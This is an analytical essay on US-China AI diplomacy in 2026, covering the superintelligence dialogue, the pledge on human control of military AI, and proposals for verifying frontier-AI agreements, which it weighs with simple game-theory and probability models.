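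Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced two short texts. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text calls it an AI dialogue and puts the next exchange "in November". Both announce a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same terms. The passages do not mention verification, inspections or any limit on what developers may build.

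They also leave the channel vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. If a model in A broke into a foreign company's systems, A could treat this as a commercial matter and stay silent without breaking its word.

Bessent went a little further in a speech on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That is close to the first half of A's announcement, but A can explain to B exactly how its developers test models and still not show that they tested this one.

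Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him variously describing the agreement as covering "any military decisions" and as covering only the launch of a "major military operation". An inspector would need to know which decisions the agreement covers in order to check compliance.

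In the Chinese account, by contrast, Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The report does not mention military decisions or say that both presidents agreed to this. The longer Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), adds that Trump named superintelligence as a field for more cooperation, alongside farm products and energy. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Neither report describes a separate round of the AI dialogue.

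The promise about military decisions is broader than the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the new promise will work. So the governments' most ambitious public commitment on AI has no published text that both have endorsed and no means of checking it.

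The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new chip curbs among the strains on the relationship. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, in Miami.

### What the developers asked for

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers jointly asked the American government to support tools that would help humanity "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to Amodo. Automated development means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. The request, known as "Pacing the Frontier", was for the means to control the pace, which is much less than a pause or a treaty. Still, a company that expects to win a race has little reason to ask for a way to slow it, so the request suggests that some of the signatories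 doubt they can slow down safely on their own.

Amodo describes verification as the missing tool because it would let each country slow down without trusting the other. The Center for American Progress took up the phrase before the September summit. It argued that time, more than chips, energy or money, is the scarcest resource for keeping AI under control, and that the two presidents could start to create more of it.

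At the summit, however, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. The government did get a channel for communicating about incidents, which might help after something has gone wrong but does not slow AI development.

### Chinese and Western scholars on common ground

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, a group of Chinese and Western scholars published a paper on verification, the subject the two governments had left out. The group included Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong on the Chinese side and Jeffrey Ding on the American side. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate, and sorts the methods into three complementary approaches.

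- Oversight-based verification would presumably take in regulators, auditors and inspectors, who have authority over a developer or a right to question it.
- Proof-based verification fits methods in which the evidence is tied to the computation, such as hashes, signed records and reruns.
- Infrastructure-based verification fits checks on the chips, cables, power supplies and buildings.

In a closed national stack, A's government controls the regulators, the records and the buildings that these approaches depend on. Combining the approaches helps most if B gets separate permission for each, so that A can't shut down all three with one decision.

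Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and work with public authorities and companies. The paper does not commit Beijing to anything, but the names on it matter as much as its content. Proposals in this field have come mostly from American and British organisations, and a Chinese official could easily dismiss those as a way to get inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

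They also discuss research on verification that both countries could trust. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined which kinds of safety research rivals could share without advancing dangerous capabilities, exposing sensitive information or giving each other a chance to do harm. They found that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. This makes sense, since a better network tap doesn't make anyone's model more capable. But the two papers share some contributors, so they are not independent opinions.

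### The Oxford findings

The most detailed case that checking is feasible is *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues. They deliberately make the problem hard by assuming that developers can train large models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can do. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty might also have to govern.

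They find that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some with existing hardware. They also find that a few subjects, above all the detailed behaviour of AI in weapons and other sensitive mobile devices, will probably be hard to verify for both technical and political reasons. Near-term research and policy, they conclude, could make later agreements easier by reducing their cost and the risk of exposing secrets.

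The table gives their ratings for different kinds of agreement.

| Kind of agreement | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | A joint project with an international goal | Yes | Yes |
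| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to an emergency in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data centres | Rules on training and deployment | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

In the first two rows, the political limit is that the sender must be able to tolerate the risk of misuse. Bessent's exchange of testing practices belongs in the top row and faces few obstacles. The promise about military decisions seems closest to the bottom row. The two governments have promised nothing in the fifth row, which covers most of what B wants to know about A's developer.

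For data centres, Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which governments would install special-purpose verification hardware in the data centres and build a jointly verified data centre like the one that Scher and Thiergart consider so hard to set up. Harack and colleagues say this could be done "within a few years if serious efforts are made". Those few years therefore begin only when governments commit money and people, and diplomacy without that commitment doesn't bring the scheme closer to completion.

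This may be too optimistic, because the four pessimistic assumptions do not include a closed national stack. Such a stack should matter less to a scheme that gets its evidence from separate hardware than to one that relies on A's chips, but someone has to make the separate hardware too. Scher, Aarne and Brundage are among the Oxford report's many co-authors, so the report's agreement with their other work is weaker support than it might seem. The five-year rating is best read as an informed judgement that nothing known makes the job impossible.

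### A treaty to stop

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants verification for a much more drastic purpose. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes halting progress towards AI that far surpasses people at every mental task, potentially for decades, until someone learns to build it safely. Countries could keep using existing models.

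The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council that other states could later join. Training above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and training between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring. The ceiling is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws, and is also below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek's R1.

The treaty would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Governments would check compliance through chip tracking, monitoring, interviews and challenge inspections. A state that broke the rules, or refused to join, could face sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt its project.

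The draft acknowledges that people would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, verification might leak secrets, and the system would create some openings for authoritarian control. It also acknowledges that the political will does not exist yet. Its case is that the alternative is worse. It argues that many experts put the chance that future AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent, and that no government would accept that risk from a nuclear power station.

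### Warnings, threats and winning

Others doubt that states need to inspect each other at all, or at least not yet.

Some proposals begin with talks about accidents. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a coordinating group with several subgroups, phased in over time and modelled on the regular talks that the two countries' navies and air forces have held since 1998 to avoid dangerous encounters. Technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists would take part, and the two sides would consult after an incident and review what happened. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue for making talks a habit before a crisis occurs. Sheehan's proposal for parallel oversight, under which each country regulates its own developers, is similarly modest.

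A second group would rely on deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state could sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, and that this threat should deter everyone from making one. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction. A large part of its appeal is that it doesn't require inspectors to enter anyone's data centre.

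Bessent speaks for those who put winning the AI competition first. He told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. He also said the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with that competition, so in his view both can continue.

Chinese views of the talks vary. After the September summit, a government spokesperson said China was willing to continue exchanges through the dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). An article from Tsinghua University says the two countries are converging on the importance of AI safety and urges both governments to move quickly. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the September agreements mainly as a way to make a stable relationship last. ABC News'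 *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes him on the value of working-level contacts and crisis management. State media are more suspicious. According to Asia Times, commentators there say Washington asked for AI talks because it fears China is gaining the upper hand, and they expect further American curbs to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

### Do both sides gain from restraint?

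Much of this disagreement comes down to how each government would rank the possible outcomes. Verification can do only so much about that.

Two rival governments face a prisoner's dilemma if both prefer joint restraint to an open race, but each would most like to race while the other holds back. Harack and colleagues think verification can make agreements work in this case, because each side can make its own restraint depend on the other's. If both governments like joint restraint best of all, each needs only reassurance that the other will hold back. But if one of them prefers an open race to joint restraint, better sensors won't help, because it doesn't want the agreement.

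MIRI thinks the second ranking is correct for both governments, because neither would win a race to build something that kills everyone. Bessent talks as though the United States has the third, at least for general AI capabilities. The remarks that Chinese state media report also fit the third ranking, if China really is about to pull ahead. People on both sides can read the other's interest in talks as a sign of weakness, which makes restraint look least attractive when one side offers it.

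The Tsinghua article gives some reason to think rankings can change. It cites Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, who called in July for urgent action on the risks of artificial general intelligence. It also finds a similar consensus emerging among Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Together with the July request, this is evidence of concern inside the industry. But in a closed national stack governments make the decision, and Washington's public position has moved much less than the developers'.

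The two states can also benefit from a narrower agreement even if they disagree about superintelligence. They share the dangers that Sheehan describes, and neither wants a malfunctioning military system to start a war. Those shared interests would support a rule on testing before release much more readily than a cap on training.

### Would the leader let inspectors in?

MIRI estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. American officials could draw opposite conclusions from such a short lead. One could argue that inspectors must stay away because a single leaked training method might erase the lead. Another could argue for letting them in because the country would be giving up only six months' advantage to learn what its rival was doing.

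The American lead in chips is longer. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry. A common limit on total computing would force the United States to leave more chips idle than China. Washington could more easily accept a limit on the size of any single training run, because American companies could use their extra chips for other work. For the same reason, Beijing might see that limit as preserving the American advantage.

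China has its own reasons to refuse. Inspectors would learn how far behind its chips are and what SMIC can actually produce. China would also be opening its data centres to the country that is trying to restrict their supply of chips. Brookings lists the link between the dialogue and export controls among the issues the two sides have to settle. Beijing could reasonably ask for relief from those controls in exchange for access, but Congress is moving to tighten them.

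The Americans and Soviets moderated their demands for inspecting each other's missile factories partly because each side would have to accept the same inspections. An AI agreement might have to be less symmetrical, for example by giving each side the same number of visits but different exemptions. Neither of the rival governments in AI has publicly offered even that.

### How much doubt could they live with?

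How confident B has to be depends on what it would lose if it were wrong. A simple model from game theory illustrates this.

Let R be the value to B if both states hold back, T if B races while A holds back, P if both race, and S if B holds back while A races. If R is greater than T and P is greater than S, B should hold back when its confidence in A's compliance, *q*, satisfies

q > (P − S) ÷ [(R − T) + (P − S)]

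Suppose, for illustration, that R is 10, T is 6, P is 4 and S is 0. B then needs to be more than 50 per cent confident. If being left behind would be a disaster, so that S is −10, the threshold rises to about 78 per cent. If T were higher than R, no amount of confidence would be enough by itself, and the agreement would need penalties.

This explains much of the disagreement over whether verification is ready. Someone who thinks a secret Chinese or American lead would decide who dominates the century sets S very low and wants near certainty that the other side is complying. MIRI fears that superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it. If so, B loses little extra by being the only one to hold back, so P and S are almost equal and B could restrain itself with very little confidence in A. B would still want excellent verification, because somebody would have to stop A.

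Whether to wait for perfect verification methods also depends on how much one missed violation would matter. Waiting makes sense if a single undetected training run could be decisive. It makes much less sense for a rule about testing, because B could tolerate some missed violations and still end up with safer models than it has now.

### After an ambiguous finding

Sooner or later a check will raise an alarm that could have an innocent explanation.

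How state B interprets an alarm about state A depends heavily on what it believed before. A check might raise an alarm 90 per cent of the time if A is cheating and 2 per cent of the time if A is honest. After an alarm, an official in B who had put the chance of cheating at 1 per cent should raise that estimate to about 31 per cent, while a colleague who started at 30 per cent should raise it to about 95 per cent. The two could then give their president opposite advice.

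A second check can bring the two officials' estimates closer together. If a separate method of the same quality also raises an alarm, the trusting official's estimate rises from 31 per cent to about 95 per cent. If it finds nothing, the suspicious official's estimate falls to about 66 per cent. But the second check has to be independent, because the same faulty cable could set off two instruments. A also has to allow it quickly, before the evidence disappears.

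Penalties under MIRI's proposed treaty go as far as disrupting a country's AI projects. The treaty would support separate verification efforts by the United States and China, so neither would have to accept an international body's conclusion. That suits two powers that don't trust anyone else's judgement, but they could reach different conclusions. If one accused the other, the accused state would initially make up half of the executive council.

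Deterrence handles ambiguity worse, because a state that relies on the threat of sabotage has to know when to carry it out. Harack and colleagues think that one-sided methods such as satellites can show only broad features of a rival's work, such as how many data centres it is building. These methods can't reliably show what the chips are computing, so B might sabotage a medical project by mistake or hold back while A built the system it feared. Deterrence therefore avoids the politics of inspection but still needs much of the information that inspection would provide.

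The incident channel could help here if A used it to explain an alarm. It would help more if the two governments had agreed beforehand who would answer, how soon, and what further evidence they would offer. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* distinguishes a channel from a process, and so far the two governments have announced only a channel.

### From a telephone line to a treaty

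The proposals differ most in how far they would let foreigners into a country's AI industry.

| Step | Access that A would have to give | What B could check |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | None | Nothing that A chose not to report |
| Exchange of testing methods | Meetings and documents | Whether the methods are good, but not whether anyone used them |
| Joint research on verification | Test equipment, which could stand at a neutral site | How well the tools work |
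| Rules for known data centres, as Harack and colleagues propose | Room for verification hardware, and sensitive records for the shared data centre | Whether the declared work kept to the rules |
| MIRI's treaty | Chip factories, every sizeable group of chips, research staff, and sites open to challenge | Declared work, hidden capacity and forbidden research |

Because the first three steps would expose almost nothing about A's developer, governments might take them soon, but the steps would also leave B's original question unanswered. The difficult step is from the third row to the fourth, when B's equipment first goes into a working data centre. A government can withdraw from a dialogue and lose very little, but withdrawing after an inspection would not take back what the inspectors had seen.

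People who favour small steps expect each one to make the next easier. Joint research is the step most likely to do this, since engineers from both countries would learn which alarms were normal before either side based an accusation on one. The danger is that leaders announce a hotline, call AI safety settled and go back to competing. That worry gained some support in November, when Bessent listed the military agreement among the trip's major achievements and defended new chip restrictions in the same interview.

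MIRI also expects to start small. Its draft includes a plan that moves in stages from present conditions to the full treaty, so it disagrees with the gradualists partly about speed. MIRI warns that monitoring will get harder as chips spread and the bottlenecks in their supply chain ease. China's effort to make its own chips is already easing one of them, and it has more time to succeed the longer talks stay in the first two rows.
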